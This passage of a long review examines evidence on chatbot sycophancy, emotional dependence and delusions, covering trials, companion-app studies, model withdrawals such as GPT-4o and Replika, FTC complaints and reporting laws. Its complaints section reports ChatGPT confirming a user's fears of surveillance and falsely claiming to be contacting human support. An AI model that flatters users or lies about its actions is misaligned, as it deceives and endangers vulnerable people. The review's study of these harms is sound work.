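At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging, but this lead shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Sadness at parting grew over the same weeks. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern known from addiction research. But the sadness rose mainly in the final week, when people were about to lose a daily routine, and some sadness at that point seems fairly normal.

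They also calculated a number needed to harm, which is how many people must be exposed for one more to be affected:

NNH = 1 / (risk in exposed group − risk in comparison group)

One extra person was harmed for every 23 who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. When warm versions combined with personal topics were compared with cold versions combined with policy debates, it was one extra person for every 11. "Harm" here means that someone's sadness at parting from the chatbot trended upwards while their liking for it trended downwards. People could meet this definition without losing a friend or missing work. The cold versions were colder than a normal chatbot, so the figures don't show what would happen if someone stopped using an ordinary one.

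People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. They did no worse than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, so the difference may reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from personal conversations. This explanation is tentative because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

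The chatbot's memory made surprisingly little difference. It made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend and AI in general seem somewhat more conscious, but didn't affect how much people liked the chatbot. This is some evidence that memory alone doesn't create dependence, at least in short daily conversations. The trial didn't test what happens when the memory contains a delusion.

The steering vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of agreement. Its result on belief in chatbot consciousness is relevant to both harms, because every user in the Stanford transcripts had misjudged the chatbot's sentience. The shift in belief was five points on a 100-point scale, which is far from a delusion. But a single conversation produced no significant change in this belief a month later, so a one-session experiment would have missed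 the effect.

Attachment was highest at a warmth setting (λ) of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behaviour, and the median 2025 model scored 0.28. The typical chatbot was therefore already fairly close to the warmth that produced the most attachment.

### Flattery and other people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) studied chatbots' agreement with users more directly. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to repair a conflict with another person than after talking to a less flattering model. They also trusted the sycophantic model more, rated its replies more highly and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their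 point of view less often, which may explain part of the effect.

"Dependence" in that title means trust and willingness to return, a much weaker condition than distress or the loss of other relationships. But the result helps explain why users preferred HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, in OpenAI's comparisons.

A longer trial, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, came out in May 2026, 13 months after OpenAI withdrew HH. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal problems over three weeks. Sycophantic conversations made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. This is closer to displacement than anything the MIT trial could measure, although three weeks is too short to show whether people lose friends.

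Even brief conversations with an AI can affect what people do. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### Why some studies find less loneliness

Other experiments have found that companion chatbots reduce loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), led by Julian De Freitas, who also led the study of manipulative farewells, combines six studies. In some, people rated their loneliness before and after one session with a companion chatbot. Another followed them for seven days and included a control group. Loneliness fell, apparently because people felt heard. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking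 to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found no significant effect on social health or relationships. Its 183 participants spent at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either talking to a companion chatbot or playing word games. With groups of about 90, the study could easily have missed a benefit or harm smaller than 0.4 standard deviations.

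*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested the wellness app Flourish on American students for six weeks, and students with the app had better well-being than those without it. Flourish, which produced no manipulative farewells in De Freitas's study, leads users from a conversation into short activities based on well-being research, so the result may not apply to a chatbot that mainly keeps talking.

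| Trial | Length | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One session to 7 days | Other activities or a control group | Less loneliness |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | 21 days | Word games | No significant social effect |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | 3 weeks | Less flattering chatbots, or none | Other people seem more effort |
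| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | A colder chatbot | More attachment, no gain in well-being |
| *AI for Proactive Mental Health* | 6 weeks | No app | Better well-being |

Most of these results are compatible. In Kirk's trial, people felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm chatbot than a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month and had no detectable effect on their general well-being. A researcher would record a benefit if they measured loneliness at the end of a conversation, but might find none after a month. Results also depend on the comparison, since a chatbot can be better than an evening alone with YouTube but worse than an evening with friends.

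### Following users for a year

The longest studies were observational, so they provide weaker evidence about cause. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Intensive users tended to remain so. Continued use was associated with lower well-being, but the indirect association was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and use in the first survey did not directly predict well-being in the second.

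Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower well-being mainly to less time spent with other people in person. They measured in-person contact only in the second survey, at the same time as current chatbot use, so they can't tell whether chatbot use reduced that contact or people turned to chatbots because they already had less of it. Intensive users, the people most likely to be dependent, were also less likely to return for the second survey.

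Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, an increase in social chatbot use predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, the direction was reversed, and people who felt less connected later used chatbots more. Both may happen, with loneliness leading people to use chatbots and that use making them lonelier. The pair cautioned that these analyses were exploratory, as quoted in PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

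Hours of use may also be a poor measure of dependence. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of a person's social network and problematic use were better predictors.

### How many people use chatbots this way

In Kirk's sample, 33 per cent had turned to AI for company, socialising or emotional support at least once in the previous year. Eight per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. Most had used general-purpose products like ChatGPT, and only 5 per cent had used a dedicated companion. If the daily figure held for all of Britain's roughly 55 million adults, about 2 million people would be daily users. That estimate is probably too high, because the researchers recruited from a website where people do paid online studies. The sample did match the census on age, gender and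 ethnicity.

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12 per cent used one for emotional or mental-health support. The larger figure can include teenagers who tried a companion once out of curiosity, so it is weak evidence of dependence.

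Anthropic's figures look much smaller. In 2025 it classed 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude as affective, meaning that people sought things like emotional support, advice or company. But a share of conversations can't be converted directly into a share of people. Suppose 1,000 users have 50 conversations each, of which 2.9 per cent, or 1,450, are affective. If these are scattered at random, the share of users with at least one is

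1 − 0.971⁵⁰ ≈ 77%

If 29 in every 1,000 users have only affective conversations, the share of affective conversations is 2.9 per cent. Among 100 million users, the same share could mean that 77 million sometimes seek support or that 2.9 million use the chatbot for nothing else. OpenAI found that emotional use is concentrated in a small group, which suggests that the reality is somewhere between the two. Even 2.9 million is a lot of people, although most of them may be well.

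### What a trial of this size can miss

Suppose that none of the 981 people in the MIT trial developed a delusion. If the true risk over the four weeks were p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest risk that is still reasonably consistent with no cases:

p ≈ 3/n = 3/981 ≈ 0.3%

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In a product with 500 million users, a risk of 0.3 per cent would mean 1.5 million people. OpenAI's weekly figure for possible psychosis or mania, 0.07 per cent, is well below the 0.3 per cent limit. At that rate, there is about an even chance that nobody in a random group of 981 users would show such signs in a given week. Rare benefits, such as a prevented suicide, are just as easy to miss.

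A trial large enough to study new psychotic illness would be impractical. At the average incidence of 26.6 cases per 100,000 people a year, about 2 in 100,000 would fall ill in four weeks anyway. Researchers would need more than a million people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

The rule of three also assumes that participants face the same risk as ordinary users. In an invented example, one user in 50 is vulnerable and has a 5 per cent risk of a delusion, while everyone else has no risk. The overall risk is 0.1 per cent, but a trial that excluded vulnerable people would find no cases, however large it was. Ethics committees have good reasons to require such exclusions, especially for the people researchers most need to study.

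Length and intensity of use matter too. Anthony Tan began his philosophical project in September 2024 and went to hospital in December, so a four-week trial starting when he did would have ended while he was still discussing ethics. Allan Brooks's spiral lasted only about three weeks, but he spent 300 hours with the chatbot in that time. Kirk's participants spent at most three and a half hours with theirs over a month.

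Kirk and colleagues included a "Report Harm" button in every conversation, and participants used it only for technical problems. That is reassuring about distress that users recognize, but less so about delusions, because people seldom report their own.

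## Model retirements and feature removals as natural experiments

People who never report their dependence on a chatbot may still show it when they lose access, because emotional dependence can include distress that nobody can observe while the product is available. Studies of people who quit by choice are likely to miss those who would suffer most, because they are the least likely to quit. When a company withdraws a product from everyone, these users lose access too, and researchers can observe how they react.

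Researchers call such an event a natural experiment if it changes conditions for some people and not for others, for reasons unrelated to how those people were already doing. A sound comparison needs data from before the change and a group that the change did not affect. The effect is then

effect = (after − before, for users who lost access) − (after − before, for users who kept it)

Suppose the share of people sleeping badly rose from 10 to 16 per cent in the first group after the change, and from 10 to 12 per cent in the second. The effect is the difference between those increases, 4 percentage points, provided the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) checked that assumption by confirming that its groups had followed similar trends beforehand. Researchers also need to measure outcomes such as sleep, work or medical care,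 and not only forum posts, because upset people post more and very ill people may stop posting.

### Replika, February 2023

On 3 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, then removed erotic role-play worldwide without warning. Companions that had reciprocated sexual messages now answered them with "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the order, Luka let users who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

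*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) draws on 12,793 posts by 3,784 users from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Programs classified the posts by mood and searched them for phrases about mental health, such as "I feel alone".

| | Before the removal | After the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Positive posts a day | 24 | 60 |
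| Negative posts a day | 23 | 141 |
| Posts mentioning mental-health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of posts about mental health rose fivefold, and the number per day rose about twentyfold because the forums also became four times busier. Neither figure is a rate among users, and 63 posts is few for an app with about 2.5 million active users. The researchers also read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly described such problems, but 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

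The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the removal. It fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after a different update in June 2023, so neither the season nor a general dislike of updates explains the rise. But there was no unaffected group of users to compare with, because the removal was global and even free users, who had never had the feature, said their companions' personalities had changed. De Freitas and colleagues concede that this part of their work cannot establish causation. Given the timing, the update almost certainly caused the complaints, but whether it made anyone ill cannot be determined from the posts.

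The team also ran an experiment in which 320 users of companion apps imagined an update. Those told that their companion had turned cold rated their mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 8 for those told that nothing had changed. The rating for a cold companion was 39 when users were able to return to the old version. These ratings are predictions about an imaginary loss, and people may cope better or worse with a real one.

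### Soulmate, September 2023

Al-Sibai reports in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down* that users of the companion app Soulmate learned in late September 2023 that it would shut down in a week. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure online. She got ethics approval within about 24 hours, Scientific American reports, and 58 users answered her open-ended questions in the days around the closure.

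Most users described losing their companion as a death, either metaphorical or literal. A few were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught, according to the Syracuse University iSchool. Most coped by saving their companion's persona and recreating it on another platform, sometimes with the companion's help.

Banks asked people directly, which gives better evidence than reading their posts. But her earliest answers came from people who already knew about the closure, so they are not a baseline. Users who felt little also had less reason to take part. The rescued personas complicate any study of withdrawal, because a user who moves a companion to a new app within days has hardly been without it.

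### GPT-4o, withdrawn twice

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it released GPT-5. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) recorded that there was no transition period. The next day, Sam Altman promised to bring the model back for paying users. By 12 August all of them had access to the model, and Altman said OpenAI would give "plenty of notice" before any future retirement.

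On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. It said that newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention delusions or dependence.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. Applied to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in late 2025, it would be 800,000 people, though the daily number was presumably lower. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers could select older models. If one user in 20 paid (an invented share), 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice.

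Users campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o. Jonathan Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition, and that one woman told the BBC she was in tears over the "death" of her AI husband, Barry. Three studies of posts about the withdrawal reached very different figures for emotional attachment.

| Study | Posts examined | Share expressing attachment |
|---|---|---|
| *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) | 74 in Japanese | 78% |
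| *The GPT-4o Shock* | 76 in English | 38% |
| Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* | 1,482 in English, 6–14 August 2025 | 27% |
| Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* | 57,419 in many languages, August 2025 to March 2026 | 15% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in definition. Wu's 15 per cent covers only posts that gave trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship as a reason to keep the model. Sixty per cent of the posts gave no reason. Of the posts that gave one, 37 per cent cited one of these, 29 per cent cited users' rights, and 28 per cent cited the lack of an equally good alternative. In Lai's sample, posts about attachment outnumbered posts about work and productivity by two to one, and 6 per cent were about both.

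The samples also come from few people. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's full collection of 61,846 posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten posts each. Even if all these accounts belonged to dependent users, they would be less than 1 per cent of 800,000.

### Character.AI's limit for under-18s

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* reports that the company began the ban in the United States on 24 November, then extended it to other countries. The company offered Stories, a format in which users choose how a plot develops, as a replacement.

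Reactions to the ban varied considerably. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026) calls it much needed but says that several users described it as "absolute hell". One self-identified teenager, quoted in *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat*, was angry but also happy because "my addiction might be over finally". In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users supported protection for minors but felt the restrictions had removed a way of coping, and wanted time to adjust.

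This was probably the best natural experiment of the four. Researchers could have compared American teenagers with those in countries where the change came later, if the gap was long enough. They could also have compared users just under 18 with users just over 18, who kept their chats but should otherwise be similar. A sudden difference in sleep or school attendance at age 18 would be hard to explain by anything other than the loss of the chats.

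*Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) says that young people could easily sign up with a false age. If half of the 17-year-olds did so, the measured difference would be about half the true one. Nobody appears to have published either comparison, or any other measurement of how these teenagers fared.

### What grief and protest can show

An angry post about a lost chatbot may come from someone who misses a companion, someone whose work has been disrupted, or someone taking part in a campaign. After Replika's change, posts mentioning refunds outnumbered those mentioning mental health by five to one. A subscriber who had paid for a feature could reasonably want a refund without being emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

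Studying how people react to an upgrade should help distinguish the loss of a relationship from the loss of a useful tool. De Freitas and colleagues asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an upgrade. Mourning averaged 21 out of 100 when the companion only understood language better, and 40 when it was also in love with more than 600 other users. People still rated the app in the second case as more capable than before, so a loss of capability can't explain their reaction. However, responses to an imaginary companion are again weak evidence.

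Campaigning is harder to separate from grief. Wu found that posts surged around the removal and the retirement, and either an organised campaign or grieving users would explain that.

Even real grief doesn't establish harm. In a survey, 120 Replika users rated how much they would mourn their companion at 64 out of 100, higher than for a favourite car, app or game character but lower than for a pet (75). Few people would consider grief for a pet a sign of harmful dependence. To identify such dependence, researchers would need to know whether the attachment had displaced other relationships or stopped someone from functioning, and for how long. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (March 2026) noted that no published study had measured the claims behind #keep4o. The studies of actual retirements and feature removals relied on posts or written answers, and none reported diagnoses or hospital visits.

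### What OpenAI could have learned from Replika

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o 30 months after Replika's change and about eight months after De Freitas and colleagues published their study. Together, the change and the study were a fairly plain warning to OpenAI that some users would experience a change in a chatbot's personality as a loss, and that letting them return to the earlier version would soften that loss. Nick Turley nevertheless told The Verge that the strength of attachment to GPT-4o was unexpected, according to Dataconomy. Altman wrote that the attachment felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology and called the sudden removal a mistake, as quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

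OpenAI had reason to expect that some ChatGPT users would be attached to GPT-4o. Its staff had watched Replika users grieve in an earlier dispute, and its survey had found voice users who were upset by changes of personality. Three days before it removed GPT-4o, it had also publicly admitted the model's failures over emotional dependency. OpenAI could argue that Replika sold companionship and that about half its users were in a romantic relationship with their companion, while most people used ChatGPT for other things. That is a fair reason to expect a smaller share of attached users than Replika had.

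A smaller reaction had come earlier that week, when about 200 people held a mock funeral in San Francisco on 2 August for Claude 3, a family of Anthropic models. The company had recently shut off three of them. Platformer wrote that it was easy at the time to dismiss many of the attendees as eccentrics.

### Measuring a planned withdrawal

Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba and ByteDance removed the companion features from their Chinese chatbots, Qwen and Doubao, on 15 July 2026, when new rules on emotional dependence took effect.

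| Withdrawal | Time to adjust | Offered instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 models, mid-2025 | About two months | Newer models |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users |
| Character.AI chat for under-18s, November 2025 | Four weeks, with a daily limit | Stories |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Newer models with adjustable warmth |
| GPT-5, February 2026 | About three months | Newer models |
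| Qwen's companions, July 2026 | None after the shutdown date | Not reported |
| Doubao's companions, July 2026 | Three months | Transfer to a sister app |

OpenAI gave much longer notice for GPT-5 than for the model with the most attached users. The two Chinese withdrawals began on the same day under the same rules, so comparing them could show whether a gradual ending causes less distress. However, any difference in distress could also be due to differences between the two apps' users.

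OpenAI could have measured the effects of retiring GPT-4o in February 2026 more reliably by withdrawing it from a random half of its users four weeks before the rest. If each half had 400,000 people, and 0.15 per cent of them showed explicit signs of suicidal planning in a normal week, the rate OpenAI reported for ChatGPT as a whole, that would be 600 people in each half. The difference between the two counts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 35, so OpenAI would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise of about 100 people, or 16 per cent. It could also have checked whether delusional conversations became less common, as John Jacquez's experience suggests they might.

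Nobody in this design would lose a model they would otherwise have kept. If the model is dangerous, though, the second half of users would be exposed to it for four more weeks, so the method suits a product the company is retiring for other reasons. Staff would need to agree in advance when to stop, and to offer help to people in distress. A bad reaction would not be a reason to keep the model forever. People coming off sedatives can also feel dreadful, and doctors usually reduce the dose slowly.

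Researchers can also ask people to stop using chatbots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group. Members of that group also saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not change significantly. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have put to a chatbot. This is better evidence that chatbots displace human contact than any of the forum studies offers, but 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity.

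The difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the experiment, but only 66 per cent of the one-day group answered that survey, compared with 76 per cent of the 14-day group. All participants had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, an offer that a severely dependent user would probably refuse.

A staged retirement would include those users, but some of them would cancel their subscriptions and disappear from the company's data. To find out what happened to them, the company would have to ask for their consent and a way to reach them outside the app before it removed the model.

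## Complaints, adverse-event reporting and new legal duties

A company can't observe users after they leave its app, but some of them, or their families, complain to a regulator. For *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, Gizmodo used a freedom-of-information request to obtain a year of complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), up to the summer of 2025. The 93 complaints included ones about subscriptions that were hard to cancel and bad advice on feeding a puppy. Gizmodo printed eight of the more disturbing ones, five of which date from February to April 2025, before Rolling Stone's article in May.

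One complaint came from the mother who reported her son's "delusional breakdown" in March and had been unable to find a contact number for OpenAI. In April a Virginia user in their early sixties reported going more than 24 hours without sleep for fear of assassination, after ChatGPT had told them stories about murder investigations and surveillance for weeks. When the user asked whether the stories were real, ChatGPT either said yes or answered in poetic language that sounded like confirmation. That month a user in Washington State reported losing their sense of reality after ChatGPT assured them for nearly an hour that they were not hallucinating, then retracted the assurance. A user in Pennsylvania complained that ChatGPT had falsely claimed to be contacting human support every hour. ChatGPT later made similar false claims to Allan Brooks.

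The FTC had removed identifying details, so Gizmodo could not verify any of this. Some people may also have used a chatbot to help write their complaints. The one from Washington is presented as "admissible testimony from within the system itself".

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counts about 200 complaints, but these cover all kinds of problems and several companies, including xAI and Anthropic. The FTC keeps them in a database meant to guide law enforcement, and an investigator searching it for fraud would have had little reason to compare the three accounts from March and April of losing touch with reality.

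### What regulators asked

The FTC had been investigating OpenAI since 2023. The agency's chair at the time, Lina Khan, was concerned about leaked personal information and false statements about people, according to Michigan Public (2023). Søren Dinesen Østergaard's editorial on delusions went online the following month. In February 2025 the American Psychological Association met with the FTC to warn about chatbots acting as unlicensed therapists, as Gizmodo reported.

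In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character.AI's maker, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. FTC (2025) describes this as a study, conducted under a power that doesn't require a specific law-enforcement purpose. It says the study concentrates on children and teenagers, but Torres, Brooks and most of the other people in the reported delusion cases were adults.

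Still, the questions went well beyond children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave companies 45 days to answer and covered the period since January 2022. The FTC asked how they looked for harm after release, which safeguards they had considered and rejected, and why. It also asked for the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of users' daily minutes on each product. Those figures would not show how much time the most extreme users spent. If 800 million people used a product, 40 million would be above the 95th percentile, and that figure would be the same whether the heaviest users spent three hours a day on it or 14.

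OpenAI published its first counts of distressed users on 27 October 2025, about when its answers to the FTC's order were due. Nobody has shown that the order prompted the post, so the timing may be a coincidence. The FTC does not appear to have published any findings from the study more than a year later. Its newer investigation, reported in September 2026, will probably look at harm from rogue AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*.

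Australia's online safety regulator published a report in March 2026 on Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, which Biometric Update summarises in *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids*. Most of these services did not refer users to support when conversations turned to suicide, and Nomi and Chub AI had no dedicated moderation staff. The findings in the summary were useful to outsiders, but they concern sexual content, suicide and age checks, not delusions.

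American state attorneys general were the first large group of officials to name the problem. In August 2025, 44 of them wrote to AI companies about child safety, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *42 Attorneys General sent letter to artificial intelligence companies* records that on 9 December, 42 wrote to 13 companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs. The number of companies is arguably 12, because the list includes both Replika and its maker, Luka.

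The Pennsylvania Attorney General, who led the group, says the attorneys general asked for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. Fox Rothschild (2025), a law firm, reports that they consider such outputs "dark patterns", meaning designs that manipulate users, and believe the outputs may already break state law. They also wanted companies to publish "detection and response timelines", according to Storyboard18's *State Attorneys General warn AI giants to fix "delusional" chatbot outputs* (2025). These timelines would have shown publicly how long detection took, but they couldn't compel companies by letter to publish them. When eight states sued OpenAI ten months later, they relied on general consumer-protection and public-nuisance law, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

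### How drug regulators find rare harms

Drug regulators learned to pool scattered cases after thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in 1957 and harmed thousands of unborn babies before doctors identified the cause in 1961. Their systems start with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, patient or relative says that something bad happened after someone took a drug. A usable report needs only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and an event.

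American drug companies must report any serious and unexpected adverse event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days of learning of it, and a report does not count as an admission that the drug caused the harm. Under a similar rule, Eugene Torres's message to OpenAI's support desk and Brooks's repeated messages would each have required the company to file a report within 15 days.

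Reviewers then apply a case definition, which states what counts as an instance of the harm. A definition would be especially important for chatbots, because people with delusions have complained about phones and televisions for decades. It might require a fixed false belief, chatbot replies that endorsed it, and a change in the person's sleep, work or relationships. A case with a dated log and a diagnosis could be classed as probable, and a case that rested on a relative's account could be classed as possible.

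The next step is to check whether people report the event unusually often for one product. The usual measure is the reporting odds ratio, which is calculated from four counts. In this example, the top row uses Gizmodo's 93 FTC complaints and treats the three accounts from March and April as cases. The counts in the bottom row are invented.

| | Delusion that the product encouraged | Any other complaint |
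|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | a = 3 | b = 90 |
| Other software | c = 10 | d = 99,990 |

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (3 / 90) / (10 / 99,990) ≈ 333

The 95 per cent confidence interval is

ROR × exp(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)) ≈ 90 to 1,230

Regulators commonly treat a ratio as a signal if it is based on at least three reports and its lower limit is above 1. With only three cases the interval is rough, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the invented row. If 200 of the 100,000 complaints about other software had described encouraged delusions, the ratio would be about 17 and the lower limit about 5. By the end of April 2025, the FTC probably had enough complaints to justify a closer look, but someone would have had to code them first.

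A signal doesn't measure risk. The ratio would double if a newspaper story prompted three more people to complain about old experiences, and it would fall by 90% if a billing failure led to 810 more complaints about subscriptions. Comparing chatbots with each other would also miss any harm they all caused equally. Regulators therefore follow up signals by reading the cases closely, then using medical records to compare users with similar non-users. For chatbots, the most useful follow-up would compare model versions, because users often switch versions on the same day for reasons unrelated to their health.

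Even this system is slow. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. For 71 of them, the agency later issued a serious warning or the maker withdrew the product. The median time from approval to the first such action was 4.2 years, and half of these times were between 2.5 and 6 years.

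ChatGPT had been public for 31 months (2.6 years) when the Times article appeared, which is fast by this standard, but the comparison with drugs is too favorable to the chatbot industry. A newspaper article is not a safety action, and companies must test drugs in trials before selling them. ChatGPT also gained hundreds of millions of users in that time, far more than most new drugs, so a rare harm should have produced enough cases to notice much sooner.

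### What the law now requires

The FDA's reporting rules for medical devices do not cover ChatGPT, because it is not sold as a treatment, no matter how many people use it as a therapist. The FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental-health care by November 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the GAO, Congress's audit office. The main AI laws with reporting or crisis duties are listed below.

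| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | How soon | Would a slow harm without a crisis qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year, and protocols on suicidal thoughts | State Office of Suicide Prevention | Yearly from 1 July 2027 | No |
| New York, companion law | Nobody | Nothing; operators must have a protocol for suicidal thoughts and remind users that they are not talking to a human | – | – | No |
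| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | Serious incidents, including death or serious harm to health | National market-surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death | Rarely, because most chatbots are not classed as high-risk |
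| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; the code of practice gives 15 days for serious harm to health and 10 for a death | Possibly, if the harm is serious and the provider suspects its model |

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by its ability to meet social needs and "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal And Legislative Scrutiny*. ChatGPT arguably fits, since the law exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. But the annual report counts referral notices rather than the people who receive them. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, so he alone would add more than 100 to the total, while Martin, the invented surveyor with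 the prime-number theory, would add nothing. A company that started sending referrals more readily would also appear to have a growing problem.

The report also has a built-in delay. A referral made in January 2026 will reach the state up to 18 months later, and one made that December at least six months later. The state must publish the data, which is an advantage over the FTC's study. But the law limits the report to the items in the table, so an operator that had noticed a rise in delusions would have nowhere in the report to record it.

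European law comes closer to covering these harms. The AI Act refers to "serious harm to a person's health" without specifying whether that includes mental health, but the code of practice for general-purpose models mentions both mental and physical harm. A psychotic episode that put someone in hospital should therefore qualify. A severe delusion might qualify even without a hospital stay, but loneliness or the gradual loss of friends probably wouldn't.

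The code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign it still have to meet the Act's duty. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. The duty falls on the maker of the underlying model, so a small companion app that runs on someone else's model would normally have no such duty. The deadlines depend on what the provider knows. Under the code, the 15 days for reporting serious harm to health start when the provider learns that its model was involved, and it must have at least a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. A relative's email might establish that suspicion if someone at the provider reads it. The Act's separate duty for high-risk systems does not yet apply.

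In January 2026 Mondaq listed bills similar to SB 243 in seven other states, and by August legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills across the country. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, warns that many of them copy age checks and bans from social-media law and could leave companies with rules that differ from state to state. That would be a particular problem for reporting, because nobody could combine the totals if one state counted referrals, another users and a third hospital stays. The deaths of teenagers prompted much of this legislation, which helps explain its focus on children and suicide.

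### A registry, a clinical code or access to the data

Olisaeloka and colleagues want safety to be a "life cycle obligation", with monitoring and adverse-event reporting after release. One way to do this is to create a public registry that takes reports from users, families, clinicians and companies. The Human Line Project already works a little like this. According to Mills Rodrigo, by June 2026 it had collected stories from 31 countries, involving all the major chatbots. Companies are not required to report to it.

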